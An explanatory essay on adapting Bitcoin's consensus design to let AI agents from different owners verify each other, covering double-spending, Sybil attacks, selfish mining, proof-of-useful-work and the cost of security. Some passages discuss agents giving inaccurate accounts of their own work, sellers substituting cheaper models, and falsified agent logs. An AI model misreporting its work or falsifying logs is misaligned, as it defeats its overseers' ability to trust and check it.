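# Bitcoin-Style Consensus as a Way for AI Agents to Verify Each Other Without a Trusted Arbiter

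## What Bitcoin does without a trusted party, and what AI agents would need checked

Bitcoin is a digital currency that works without a bank. Many computers keep copies of one public record of payments, and the people who run them need not know or trust each other. The copies stay in agreement even though anyone may join and some participants may cheat. The design comes from Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* (2008), a paper published under a pseudonym, and the network started in 2009.

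Since 2025, several writers have proposed borrowing from this design for AI systems. Language models increasingly work as agents, programs that act on someone's behalf and exchange messages with other programs. An agent that buys work from another owner's agent usually cannot see how the seller produced it. Because Bitcoin lets strangers keep a common record with nobody in charge, a similar design might let agents verify each other without an arbiter. How far the design applies to agents depends on what Bitcoin's participants check, which is less than people tend to assume.

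### The double-spending problem

A digital coin is data, and anyone can copy data. A customer who pays a baker with a file still has the file and can send it to a florist too. This is the double-spending problem. Cash avoids this problem because the customer hands over the banknote. Ordinary electronic payments avoid it because a bank keeps the accounts, so it can honour the first payment and refuse the second.

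Cryptography had solved part of the problem well before 2008. A digital signature uses two mathematically related keys, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner shares. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. Nakamoto defined a coin as a chain of such signatures. Each owner transfers the coin by signing a statement that contains the next owner's public key, so a recipient can check the whole line of ownership. But the recipient cannot tell from the signatures whether an earlier owner had already signed the same coin over to somebody else. To rule that out, somebody has to know about every transaction ever made.

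In earlier digital cash schemes, every coin went back after each payment to a mint, a company that checked and reissued it, so the whole currency depended on that company. *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, Nakamoto's mailing-list announcement of 1 November 2008, listed "No mint or other trusted parties" among the new system's main properties. In Bitcoin, payers broadcast their transactions to the network, and the participants agree on a single order in which the transactions arrived. Only the earliest transfer of a coin counts. The part of the mint's checking that Bitcoin had to replace was therefore deciding which of two properly signed payments came first.

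### How strangers keep one ledger

A ledger is a list of transactions, and a node is a computer that takes part in the network. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes full nodes, which store the entire ledger and check transactions, from lightweight nodes, which leave that to others. Nodes add transactions to the ledger in batches called blocks, and each block contains a hash of the block before it.

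A hash function turns data of almost any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a function common in such systems, has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible outputs. Changing a single bit of the input gives a completely different output, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs that produce the same one. Yaga and colleagues calculated that the entire Bitcoin network, at its 2015 speed of 300 quadrillion hashes a second, would need roughly 36 trillion years to find such a pair. A hash can therefore serve, for practical purposes, as a fingerprint of the data. If someone alters an old payment, the hash of its block changes and no longer matches the one recorded in the next block, so every node can detect the change. The technique works on any data. A company that publishes the hash of an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) commits to those weights,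 because anyone who compares the hashes can tell if it later swaps in others.

Fingerprints expose tampering, but they don't settle which of two intact versions of the ledger is the real one. For that the nodes need a consensus protocol, a set of rules that lets many machines agree on one record even if some of them fail or send false information. Crashed machines are easier to handle than Byzantine participants, which may break the rules in any way, for instance by sending different information to different neighbours. The name comes from a 1982 thought experiment about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. In Bitcoin's protocol, nodes use computing power to compete for the chance to add a block (proof of work) and accept the chain that took the most work to build.

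Computer scientists judge a consensus protocol by what it guarantees to honest participants, meaning those who follow the rules. *Consistency* means that honest participants never settle on conflicting records. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) defines this formally by requiring that, for any two lists of confirmed transactions held by honest participants, even at different times, one list must be an initial segment of the other. One participant's list may therefore be shorter than another's but may not contradict it. *Liveness* means that honest participants regularly add new transactions as long as the network delivers messages on time. This second guarantee is necessary because a protocol that never records anything is perfectly consistent.

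The third guarantee, *validity*, is that whatever the participants decide obeys rules fixed in advance. Bitcoin's rules require, for example, that signatures match and that the coin is still unspent. Each node checks the rules for itself and rejects a block that breaks them, however many others have accepted it. The nodes collectively decide the order of payments, because two payments of the same coin may each be valid alone and the network has to pick one. An AI version of the scheme would need its own equivalent of these rules.

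Any scheme that counts participants also has to deal with the Sybil attack, in which one party gains influence by posing as many. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under assumptions he considered unrealistic. In *Permissionless Consensus* (2023), Andrew Lewis-Pye and Tim Roughgarden give a short argument for why protocol design alone cannot solve the problem. They consider an unlimited supply of players split into two camps. In the first case, everyone is honest, camp A starts with the input 0 and camp B with the input 1, and the protocol brings them all to a common output, say 0. In the second case, every player receives 1, but the members of camp A are dishonest and behave exactly as honest players with input 0 would. Camp B sees the same messages as before, so it outputs 0 again. This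 violates validity, which here means that if all honest players start with the same input, they must output it. If the common output had been 1, the same argument would work with the camps exchanged. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden conclude that the dishonest players' power has to be limited by something scarce and costly to acquire.

Bitcoin still requires some trust. Yaga and colleagues note that its users rely on, among other things, the soundness of the cryptography, the competence of the software's developers, and the absence of a secret coalition with more than half of the block-producing power. In 2013, a flaw in a new version of the most popular Bitcoin program split the ledger into two competing chains. The developers had to choose one, and they went back to the old version. "Without a trusted party" means only that nobody has the standing authority to certify a payment.

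### What one agent cannot see about another

Infrastructure for dealings between agents with different owners is starting to appear. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced plans for an Agent Name Service that would let operators verify whom an agent represents and whether its code and operational history remain unchanged. Roberts (2026) writes in a *Fortune* column, *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'*, that the brokerage Robinhood has put OpenAI and Anthropic agents into an app with 29 million customers, and that the internet company Cloudflare now has tools that let businesses charge agents in a digital currency.

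Suppose a small software firm's agent buys a security review of the firm's code from a stranger's agent. The seller says that a certain large model produced the review, that the code is safe to release, and that the reviewer read every file. The buyer can see the text of the review but not the machine that produced it. The seller can make all three claims without effort, and each would take quite different evidence to confirm.

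The first is an *execution claim*, a claim that a given output came from running a given model on a given input. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, write the property as an equation:

Output = Program(Input)

The seller has a motive to substitute a smaller model, because it costs less to run and the buyer may never notice. Allen and colleagues remark that it is not uncommon for organisations to be suspected of running a different program from the one they advertise. But an execution claim is about a specific past computation, so someone with the same model and input could in principle run it again and compare the results.

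"The code is safe" is an *answer claim*, a claim that the output is correct, whatever produced it. The seller may have cheated by using a cheaper model that happened to be right, or may have run the promised model exactly as agreed, and the model missed a vulnerability. In the second case, a perfect proof of execution would establish only that the promised model made the mistake. One working attack refutes the claim that the code is safe, while a second reviewer who also finds nothing adds only some confidence.

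The assurance about reading every file is a *conduct claim*, an agent's statement about what it did or why. Part of it is a question of execution, since a buyer who can establish the model's exact input can see whether it included every file. But an agent on a long task opens files, calls tools, drops material it considers irrelevant and then writes a summary of its own work, which may be wrong. Even if a file was in the input, that doesn't show that it affected the verdict. Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *Who's Watching the Machines?* (2026) calls the distance between what a machine does and what anyone can verify the "Verifiability Gap".

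A Bitcoin payment also contains a claim, roughly "this coin is mine and I haven't spent it". It resembles an answer claim, except that the ledger already contains everything needed to test it. If a ledger has to record outside facts, such as whether a parcel arrived, its nodes can't test those entries themselves. Engineers call this the oracle problem.

### Who proposes the analogy, and who doubts it

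*A Hashgraph-Inspired Consensus Mechanism for Reliable Multi-Model Reasoning* (Ogunsina and Ogunsina, 2025) is the most literal proposal. It treats models from competing companies as untrusted nodes that share their answers and revise them until they converge. The design is based on Hashgraph, a consensus protocol in which nodes exchange messages along with the history of who told whom. Ogunsina and Ogunsina hope that a hallucination (a plausible falsehood that a model makes up) will die out because no other model repeats it. They expect the group to tolerate hallucinating models as Hashgraph tolerates Byzantine nodes, which can make up to a third of its network. They offer a design with a theoretical argument, and the prototype they describe passes every message through one central orchestrator. They present the orchestrator as a simplification, but for now it is a trusted party.

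Aitken (2025), in a forum post, suggests the simpler method of asking a hundred different models the same question and releasing the answer only if, for example, eighty agree. A casual chatbot might need only 60% agreement, while a legal tool might need 95% or more. Aitken acknowledges that models with similar training may make the same errors, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

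Roberts reports on a different use of Bitcoin's ideas by the Advanced AI Society, whose leader, Tricia Wang, objects that overseeing agents currently means trusting either the companies that build them or an outside evaluator such as METR. Her group wants a standard called "proof of control", which would use distributed ledgers and cryptographic proofs to make agents show that they are authorised to do what they do, and to prevent them from falsifying their logs. The first version, which Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust hosts as a community lab, ties the evidence to a known operator, so it does not offer the anonymity that Bitcoin allows.

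These proposals use similar terms but largely different mechanisms. The first two use agreement among models to support answer claims. Wang's group aims for tamper-evident records, mostly to support conduct claims, without a vote on the quality of an agent's work.

The main sceptics work on blockchains themselves. In a survey edited by Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels, Allen and colleagues describe as a misconception the idea that recording a model's inferences on a blockchain makes them trustworthy. An entry stating that model X received question Y and returned answer Z does not prove that X ran, and even proof that it ran would not show that Z deserves belief. Hostility to blockchains is an unlikely motive, since Juels is also chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, a blockchain company, and Allen and colleagues endorse narrower uses, such as publishing hashes of open-weight models so that users can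 confirm they have an unmodified copy. They conclude that AI and blockchains are at a very early stage of meaningful integration. Their objection applies most strongly to plans that rely on the record alone. Ogunsina and Ogunsina, and Aitken, rely on the vote, so their case depends on whether the conditions that make Bitcoin's vote meaningful also hold among models.

### Three assumptions to test

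Bitcoin depends on Nakamoto's assumption that honest nodes together control more computing power than any cooperating group of attackers. "Honest" means only that a node follows the protocol. That is enough for Bitcoin, because a node that follows the protocol with working software will not be mistaken about whether a signature matches. A language model can follow every instruction in good faith and still be wrong about the code it reviewed, so if agents checked each other's answers this way, a majority would have to be correct as well as honest.

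Bitcoin also needs work that is hard to do and easy to check. In a small demonstration by Yaga and colleagues, a computer made 10,730,896 guesses before it solved a puzzle of the kind Bitcoin uses, and confirming the solution took a single hash. Some of what agents produce is similarly easy to check. For example, a working attack on a program may take days to find and seconds to test. But if an agent reports that no such attack exists, a buyer who wants to be sure may have to pay for much the same review again.

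The third assumption is that anonymous identities are easy to create but give their owner no extra influence. Bitcoin users can create as many keys as they like, and Nakamoto rejected one vote per internet address because an attacker could acquire many addresses. Bitcoin instead counts votes by computing power, so extra keys add no votes. Agents are at least as easy to multiply. An owner can run the same model under a hundred names, and a hundred matching reviews may then amount to one opinion. Charging for each vote would make faking a crowd more expensive, but it would not make the reviews independent, and a wealthy owner could still buy them all.

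## How Bitcoin agrees on one history, and what a majority can and cannot do

A Bitcoin node votes by choosing which block to build on, and its vote counts in proportion to its computing power. The procedure has only a few steps, and whether AI agents could use it depends a good deal on which of those steps involve a vote.

### One block, step by step

Suppose the customer pays the baker in bitcoin. The customer's software signs the payment and broadcasts it to nearby nodes, which pass it on. The message only has to reach someone who is building a block, not everyone on the network.

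The nodes that build blocks are called miners. Each miner gathers recent payments into a candidate block and adds the hash of the latest block it has accepted. It also includes a payment of new coins to itself, which counts only if the block ends up in the ledger. To complete the block, the miner must find a proof of work. The block's header contains a meaningless number called the nonce, which the miner can change freely. The miner hashes the header and compares the result, read as a number, with a target. If the result is below the target, the block is complete. Otherwise the miner changes the nonce and tries again.

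Nobody knows a better way to find a valid hash than guessing. SHA-256 has 2<sup>256</sup> possible outputs, so with a target of *d* the search takes about 2<sup>256</sup>/*d* attempts on average. A miner who has searched for an hour has the same chance of success in the next second as one with equal hardware who has just started. A miner with a tenth of the network's hashing speed therefore finds about a tenth of the blocks, however many identities it uses. Nakamoto called this "essentially one-CPU-one-vote".

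The winner broadcasts the finished block, and every full node checks it independently. Each node hashes the header once to confirm the work and applies the validity rules to every payment. If any check fails, the node discards the block. Otherwise it accepts the block, and a miner shows its acceptance by starting to search for the next block on top of it.

The work is tied to the block's exact contents. If anyone alters the block, its new hash will almost certainly miss the target, so a forger has to repeat the search for that block and every block after it. But proof of work shows only that somebody used computing power. A miner could do the same work on a block full of forged payments, so nodes check the contents separately.

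Every 2,016 blocks, the nodes adjust the target so that blocks keep arriving about ten minutes apart. Adding miners therefore makes the puzzle harder without speeding up the ledger.

Sometimes two miners find a block at nearly the same time, and the chain forks. Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, put the rate at about one accidental fork per 60 blocks. Each miner works on whichever block reached it first and keeps the other in reserve. The next block breaks the tie, and everyone moves to the chain that is now ahead. This is called the longest-chain rule, but Eyal and Sirer point out that nodes compare the expected work behind each chain rather than the number of blocks. If nodes counted blocks, an attacker could win with a long run of easy ones. Payments from the abandoned block can go into a later one if they are still valid.

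The newest blocks are therefore provisional, and the baker has to decide how many to wait for before handing over the bread.

### The odds of rewriting the past

Suppose the customer is also a miner with a share *q* of the network's computing power, and honest miners have the rest, *p* = 1 − *q*. The customer pays the baker and secretly starts a second chain in which the same coin goes back to the customer. If the secret chain overtakes the public one after the baker has delivered, every node will switch to it and the payment will disappear. The baker can keep the customer from building this chain in advance by creating a new key for the sale and revealing it just before the customer signs.

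Nakamoto treated this race as a version of the gambler's ruin, a classic problem about a player who bets repeatedly and hopes to climb back to even. Each new block shortens the attacker's deficit by one with probability *q* and lengthens it by one with probability *p*. Call the chance of ever making up a single block *r*. Either the attacker finds the next block, or the attacker falls two behind and has to make up one block twice. So

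r = q + p·r<sup>2</sup>

which has two solutions, 1 and *q*/*p*. When *q* is smaller than *p*, the correct one is *q*/*p*. An attacker who is *z* blocks behind has to do this *z* times in a row, so the chance of ever catching up is (*q*/*p*)<sup>*z*</sup>. With 10% of the power and a deficit of six blocks, that is (1/9)<sup>6</sup>, about two in a million. With 30% it is (3/7)<sup>6</sup>, about 0.6%.

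These figures flatter the baker, because the attacker has been mining all the while and is probably not a full *z* blocks behind. In the time honest miners need on average for *z* blocks, the attacker finds λ = *zq*/*p* blocks on average. Nakamoto modelled the attacker's actual count with a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many random events fall within a fixed time. Multiplying the probability of each count *k* by the chance of closing the remaining gap, and adding up, gives

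P = 1 − Σ<sub>k=0…z</sub> (λ<sup>k</sup> e<sup>−λ</sup> / k!) · (1 − (q/p)<sup>z−k</sup>)

For *q* = 0.1 and *z* = 1, λ is 1/9. The chance that the attacker has found no blocks yet is e<sup>−1/9</sup>, or 0.8948, and the attacker then catches up one time in nine, which contributes 0.0994. The formula counts having already found at least one block as success, and the chance of that is 0.1052. The attacker's total chance of success is therefore 0.2046.

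Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2017), in *Double spend races*, found a mistake in Nakamoto's calculation. It assumes that the honest blocks take exactly their average time, but the time varies, and a slow stretch gives the attacker longer to work. The number of blocks the attacker finds in that time follows a negative binomial distribution. For *z* = 1 the correct answer is exactly 0.2, slightly better for the baker than Nakamoto's. From two blocks on, the true risk is generally higher than his figure, and the gap widens with depth.

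| Attacker's share | Blocks waited | Original estimate | Exact risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 20.46% | 20.00% |
| 10% | 2 | 5.10% | 5.60% |
| 10% | 5 | 0.091% | 0.178% |
| 10% | 6 | 0.024% | 0.059% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.00012% | 0.00079% |
| 30% | 5 | 17.7% | 19.8% |
| 30% | 10 | 4.17% | 6.51% |
| 30% | 20 | 0.25% | 0.87% |
| 30% | 30 | 0.015% | 0.128% |
| 30% | 50 | 0.00006% | 0.0031% |

To push the risk below 0.1%, the baker needs six blocks against an attacker with 10% of the computing power, 32 against one with 30%, and 539 against one with 45%. Nakamoto had calculated five, 24 and 340. At ten minutes a block, six blocks take an hour and 539 take almost four days.

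Nakamoto's main conclusion still holds after the correction. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco prove that the risk falls exponentially, and at large depths each further block multiplies it by roughly 4*pq*. That factor is 0.36 for a 10% attacker, 0.84 at 30% and 0.99 at 45%. At 50% it reaches 1, and waiting no longer helps. An attacker with more than half the power finds blocks faster than everyone else combined, so they eventually catch up however long the baker waited. An attacker with exactly half will also catch up eventually if they never give up.

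Bitcoin can tolerate many dishonest people as long as they don't act together. When a correspondent objected in 2008 that criminals already ran networks of 100,000 hijacked machines, Nakamoto replied that honest miners together need only have more computing power than the largest single attacker. Criminals with smaller networks who mine for the coins count as honest here, since they extend the public chain like everyone else.

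### What the proofs guarantee

The catch-up calculation covers only one attack. An attacker might also delay other miners' messages, or feed them rival branches so that they split their power. Garay, Kiayias and Leonardos (2024), in *The Bitcoin Backbone Protocol*, proved guarantees against attackers who may deviate in any way they like, by establishing three properties of the chain:

- *Common prefix*: if an honest node cuts the last *k* blocks off its chain, what remains is also the beginning of every other honest node's chain, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the security parameter grows.
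- *Chain growth*: honest nodes' chains keep getting longer at some minimum rate.
- *Chain quality*: an attacker with *t* of the *n* equal units of computing power contributes at most a share *t*/(*n* − *t*) of the blocks.

Together these give the ledger consistency (which Garay and colleagues call persistence) and liveness. The proof assumes that the attacker has less than half of the hashing power, that messages travel much faster than miners find blocks, that nobody can forge signatures, and that the number of participants stays fixed.

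The guarantee holds only with high probability. *Permissionless Consensus* includes an allowed probability of failure in its definitions and considers runs of limited length, because a protocol that relies on chance can't guarantee consistency forever.

The assumption about delays matters because honest miners are spread around the world. While a new block travels, miners who haven't yet received it keep extending the old one, and much of that work is wasted. An attacker with all the machines in one building doesn't lose work this way. *Rigorous and Generalized Proof of Security of Bitcoin Protocol* (Blake, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for security, which is that the attacker must find blocks more slowly than the honest chain would grow if every honest block suffered the longest possible delay. The paper also repairs an earlier proof that wrongly treated the gap between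 the honest chain and the attacker's chain as a random walk.

To put numbers on this condition, suppose every honest block takes the full delay to arrive. Each step of the honest chain then takes that delay plus the time honest miners need to find the next block. With ten-minute blocks and a ten-second delay, Bitcoin can tolerate an attacker with up to about 49.8% of the power, so "under half" is a fair summary. If messages took ten minutes, the limit would drop to about 38%. Garay and colleagues think this partly justifies Bitcoin's slow pace, and they warn that their analysis can't show that currencies with much faster blocks are secure by assuming only an honest majority.

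The delay could be a serious problem for AI agents. A node should check a block before building on it, so checking time adds to the delay. Bitcoin's checks are quick, but if each node had to repeat a long model computation before accepting an entry, blocks would have to come much further apart or the system could withstand only a smaller attacker.

### What no open network can guarantee

Bitcoin works in what *Permissionless Consensus* calls the *fully permissionless* setting. Anyone may join or leave at any time under any number of names, and the protocol has no list of current participants. At the other extreme, the *permissioned* setting has a fixed list of participants, such as a company's own servers. A node with such a list can count replies and stop waiting once it has enough, which in classic protocols is typically more than two-thirds of the participants. A Bitcoin node can't do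 this because it doesn't know how many miners are active.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden proved several limits on what any protocol can achieve under these conditions. One is that no deterministic protocol, meaning one that uses no randomness, can guarantee that it will ever reach agreement. This is true even if honest participants' messages arrive on time and the faulty participants have only a tiny share of the resources and do nothing worse than crash or send messages late. Bitcoin avoids this limit by using randomness and accepting a small risk of failure.

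Network delays impose another limit, which is harder to get around. If the network may go through a period of unknown length in which messages can take arbitrarily long, no protocol can reach agreement with high probability, even if every participant is honest. *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2021) had already shown this for proof-of-work protocols.

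Suppose a broken cable splits the miners into two groups that can't communicate. Neither group can tell whether the other has stopped mining or its messages are just late. Each group has to carry on, because otherwise the ledger would stop whenever miners left. But if both groups are still mining, they may confirm conflicting payments. Once the cable is repaired, Bitcoin's rule has all miners adopt the chain with more work, and a payment on the other chain may disappear however many confirmations it had.

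If attackers with half or more of the power make honest participants confirm conflicting payments, no protocol in this setting can guarantee evidence that identifies the attackers. *Permissionless Consensus* adapts this result from a theorem by Neu, Tas and Tse. Systems that punish cheats by confiscating their deposits therefore need to know more about who is taking part.

A market where owners start and stop agents at will, under any names they like, is much like the fully permissionless setting. A public register of agents would make the market more permissioned and allow stronger guarantees. But someone would have to decide which agents to admit, and that is a form of trusted authority.

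### Why miners might break the rules

All of these guarantees assume that miners with more than half of the power follow the protocol. Nakamoto expected self-interest to keep them honest, because even an attacker with a majority should earn more by collecting new coins than by undermining a currency that holds the attacker's own wealth. But Eyal and Sirer showed that miners with well under half of the power can earn more by deviating from the protocol than by following it.

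In *selfish mining*, a group of miners that finds a block keeps it secret and builds on it while everyone else works on the old chain. If the group gets two blocks ahead, it waits until the others have almost caught up and then publishes everything. Its chain is longer, so the network discards the honest miners' recent blocks. If the others find a block while the group is only one ahead, the group publishes at once and hopes to win the tie. Both sides waste work, but honest miners waste more, so the group's share of the blocks in the ledger ends up larger than its share of the computing power.

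Whether this pays depends on how often the group wins ties. Let γ be the fraction of honest miners who end up working on the group's block in a tie. Selfish mining then beats honest mining once the group's share of the power exceeds

(1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ)

The share of mining power a group needs to profit from withholding blocks is one third if it never gets its block out first, one quarter if honest miners split evenly between the competing blocks, and zero if the group always gets its block out first. Even in the first case, Eyal and Sirer's revenue formula gives a group with 40% of the power about 48% of the rewards. They feared that other miners would join such a group for the extra income until it had a majority.

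They also found that a group can use fake identities to help its attack. It floods the network with nodes that do no mining but listen for new blocks, hold back other miners' blocks and spread the group's own. Because Bitcoin counts votes by computing power, these nodes add nothing to the group's voting power, but they do influence which blocks other miners receive first. This raises γ and so lowers the threshold for a profitable attack.

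Selfish mining is less tempting in practice than the formula suggests because a pool that tries it loses money at first. The pool sacrifices some of its own blocks from the start, but the puzzle only becomes easier at the next adjustment, and adjustments are normally about two weeks apart. *Mining Power Destruction Attacks in the Presence of Petty-Compliant Mining Pools* (2025) calculates this initial loss for a real mining pool with a 29% share.

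Miners have also attempted a takeover of a live network at least once. In 2025 Qubic, a blockchain network that directs its miners' machines to outside tasks, had them mine the privacy-focused currency Monero and advertised a "51% takeover". *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) attributes 13,782 of the 58,944 observed blocks to Qubic, an average share of about 23%. Qubic's share approached or exceeded half in some hours, but never over a whole day or week. The network discarded more blocks than usual and nodes had to replace longer stretches of recent history, but Qubic earned no more than it would have by mining honestly.

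I would not read too much into one campaign, especially a clumsy one in which Qubic's miners produced two competing blocks on the same parent at least eleven times. But the episode does weaken the argument from self-interest in a different way, because an attacker who profits elsewhere may be willing to lose money on the attack. Qubic reported using its proceeds to support the price of its own token, and Lee and Kim leave open whether it had reasons to disrupt Monero beyond mining rewards.

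### The vote decides order, and each node checks validity

A miner with 60% of the mining power can pay the baker, wait for any number of confirmations, and then publish a longer chain in which the coin went elsewhere. It can ignore everyone else's blocks and collect all the rewards. It can also keep a particular person's payments out of the ledger for as long as its majority lasts.

A majority of miners still can't spend the baker's coins, because it can't produce the baker's signature. It also can't pay itself more new coins than the rules allow, because full nodes would reject the block. According to Nakamoto, an attacker who overpowers the network can only take back money the attacker spent, "like bouncing a check". This is right about theft but leaves out censorship. If most miners switched to looser rules, they would build a separate ledger, and nodes that kept the old rules would ignore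 it.

Garay and colleagues make this division explicit by giving their chain-building protocol a separate, fixed test, the "content validation predicate" *V*, which accepts or rejects the contents of a chain. The designer of each application chooses *V* in advance, and every node can run it alone and get the same result. Nodes vote only on which of the histories that pass to keep.

The arrangement works because checking a result takes much less computation than producing it. Forging a signature is infeasible, while checking one takes a fraction of a second, so every full node can repeat every check. The protection depends on the checks being correct, and in 2010 a software bug let through an invalid payment.

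Users who don't run the checks lose this protection. Nakamoto described a lightweight method in which a user stores only the block headers. The user can confirm that a payment is in a block and that more blocks follow it, but has to take the payment's validity on trust. An attacker with a majority can fool such a user with made-up payments for as long as the majority lasts. Similarly, a buyer who has no way to test a security review can see only that others have accepted it.

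Proposals to have models vote on answers, such as those by Ogunsina and Ogunsina and by Aitken, put everyone in this position. For a claim such as "this code is safe", there is usually no easy test to serve as *V*, so the vote replaces it. That gives the majority a power it doesn't have in Bitcoin. If enough models wrongly approve vulnerable code, the system will certify it as safe, and no node has a rule for rejecting it.

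Nakamoto suggested that Bitcoin's chain could settle Byzantine agreement, in which participants start with their own yes-or-no values and must end with a common one. Garay and colleagues found that the suggested method reliably respects the honest participants' shared value only if the attacker's computing power is negligible. They then had miners write their values into blocks and took the majority, which works against attackers with less than a third of the power. The limit is below one half because of chain quality, since an attacker with 40% of the power may contribute up to two-thirds of the blocks. A more elaborate protocol, in which each vote carries its own proof of work, raises the limit to one half.

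But even that protocol guarantees only that if all honest participants start with the same value, they will end with it. If honest models start with different answers, this guarantee doesn't determine which answer wins. If they all start with the same wrong answer, a working protocol must return it.

Bitcoin's kind of vote suits some questions about agents. A ledger can settle questions about order, such as which of two agents accepted a job first, or whether a seller published the hash of its model before it saw the test questions. The design also suits a claim to have found a working attack on a program, because every node can run the attack, and that test can serve as *V*.

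## Putting a price on votes when identities are free

Giving each identity one vote fails when anyone can create many identities, so Bitcoin weights votes by computing power instead. A network of agents could do the same, or it could weight votes by deposits, test results, track records or official credentials. These options differ in how hard they are to fake and in who gains control.

### Why a network can't count heads

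Douceur proved his result about Sybil attacks for an unusually favorable network, in which every message reaches everyone and nobody can block it. Even there, participants know a stranger only by the name it uses. Without an authority to vouch for strangers, the direct way to establish that two names belong to different machines is to set a task that one machine couldn't do alone.

Such a test has two weaknesses. It can't be harder than the weakest legitimate participant can manage, so someone with a thousand times those resources can pass it as a thousand participants. Everyone also has to take it at the same moment. If the network admits newcomers one at a time, a single machine can pass the test, collect a name and start again, because its computing power is free again after each test. Storage is a partial exception because the network can keep requesting excerpts of the data each name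 is supposed to hold, but this leaves the disk unavailable for much else.

Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help much. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, an attacker who controls five names can admit any number of others. An attacker with the resources for only one name can still gain more if members test newcomers at different times. With 100 honest members, the attacker can approach them in 20 groups of five, under a new name each time, and end up with 20 names. A network that can tolerate a third of its names being dishonest could then tolerate only one dishonest participant in 60.

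Bitcoin avoids the timing problem because it has no admission test. Each block is a new contest that all miners enter at once, and a guess made for one identity can't also count for another. Miners with more computing power still have an advantage.

An agent's vote may cost very little. If a security review costs 50 cents to generate, an owner can have one model produce a thousand favourable reviews under a thousand names for $500.

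### Computing power that also does useful work

Agents already do a great deal of computing, and that work could count toward their votes in place of hashing that has no other use. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) describes a protocol that could do this. Most of the computing in language models is multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Under the protocol, each multiplication also gives whoever runs it a chance to add the next block.

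The miners have to be free to choose their own matrices, or the results would be of no use to them. But a cheat could then choose trivial ones, such as matrices full of zeros. The protocol prevents this by adding noise. The miner hashes its two matrices, *A* and *B*, together with a seed that nobody could have known in advance. The hash determines two noise matrices, *E* and *F*, and the miner computes

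(A + E) · (B + F)

If the noise is completely random, this product is equally hard to compute whatever *A* and *B* are. But an honest miner who wants the plain product *A*·*B* then needs two more multiplications to remove the noise, making three times as much work as for a cheat who only wants the lottery ticket.

Komargodski and colleagues therefore use simpler noise, in which each noise matrix is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. For *n*-by-*n* matrices, if the tall matrix has *r* columns, removing the noise takes on the order of *n*<sup>2</sup>*r* steps, compared with *n*<sup>3</sup> for the main multiplication. If *n* is 40,000, a size found in large language models, and *r* is 128, this adds about 1% to the work.

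The simpler noise also lets a miner cheat by submitting zeros, since the miner then only has to multiply *E* by *F*, which is now easy. To prevent this, the protocol draws the lottery ticket from the intermediate results of the multiplication instead of the final product, so the miner has to carry out the prescribed steps. The scheme's security depends on a conjecture that a certain set of random equations has no shortcut.

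With this fix, multiplying matrices of zeros is as hard as multiplying any others. That is good for a consensus protocol, but it also means a valid proof doesn't show that the matrices came from an AI model or that anyone wanted the answer.

A cryptocurrency called Pearl has used the method since April 2026. Its partner Together AI, which rents out computing for AI, presented it as a way to offset the cost of AI workloads in *Together AI and Pearl Research Labs Team Up to Reduce the Cost* (Arora, Cases and colleagues, 2026). In *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Basu (2026) examined what the miners were computing. He wrote a miner that multiplied random numbers, and a mining pool accepted 44 of its submissions. The most common mining program contained thousands of text strings related to matrix multiplication and none related to running a language model. Basu estimates that running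 a model alongside would slow mining by 10–30%, which gives miners a good reason not to run one.

Basu concludes that the network, with computing power equivalent to about 320,000 graphics cards, produces no useful AI computation. This goes further than his evidence. The pool he studied had about a fifth of the network's power, a search for text strings can miss things, and miners elsewhere may be using real workloads. But he is clearly right that the rules don't require useful work. Such a rule would also be hard to add. The random numbers miners now use have a different statistical distribution from real model weights, but Basu found that a miner could imitate the real distribution closely enough to pass a simple check, with negligible overhead.

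Requiring a paying customer for each computation would not solve this either. Demirel (2026), in *Proof of Demand Is Not Proof of Work*, notes that when names are free, a miner can pose as its own customer and pay itself, which costs it nothing. Demirel proposes destroying part of every payment as a tax. This makes each faked sale cost something, though it does not show that the customer is real.

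### How much honest voters have to earn

Whatever form the computing takes, the network has to pay for enough of it to make an attack unprofitable. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, works out how much that is. Let *N* be the amount of computing power that honest miners supply, *c* the cost of running one unit of it for the time it takes to find a block, and *p* the reward for a block. Miners join as long as there is a profit to make, so in equilibrium their costs equal the reward:

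N · c = p

An attacker needs slightly more power than all the honest miners combined. If the attack takes as long as *t* blocks, it costs about *t*·*N*·*c*. To deter an attack that would gain *V*, this cost has to be larger than *V*, and substituting the first equation gives

t · p > V

Budish reports that Bitcoin's miners have earned about $250,000 per block in recent years, or $36 million a day. At that rate, an attack lasting six blocks would cost about $1.5 million. To make a $1 billion theft unprofitable, Bitcoin would have to pay its miners about $167 million per block, or $24 billion a day, whether or not anyone ever attacked. Even that may not be enough, because a successful attacker also collects the block rewards. Budish finds that under ideal conditions for the attacker, the net cost of an attack is zero.

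Banks get security more cheaply than Bitcoin does. A bank robber has to overcome the guards at one branch and the police, who protect many branches at once, and then faces prison. Bitcoin has only the equivalent of the guards, and it needs enough of them at every moment to resist the largest attack anyone might attempt.

The same arithmetic applies to agents that vote with rented computing power. Suppose their verdict on a piece of code releases a $1 million payment, and an attacker needs a majority for only one round of voting. The network would have to pay the honest voters about $1 million for that round. It would be cheaper to hire a security firm that has a reputation to lose and that the buyer can sue.

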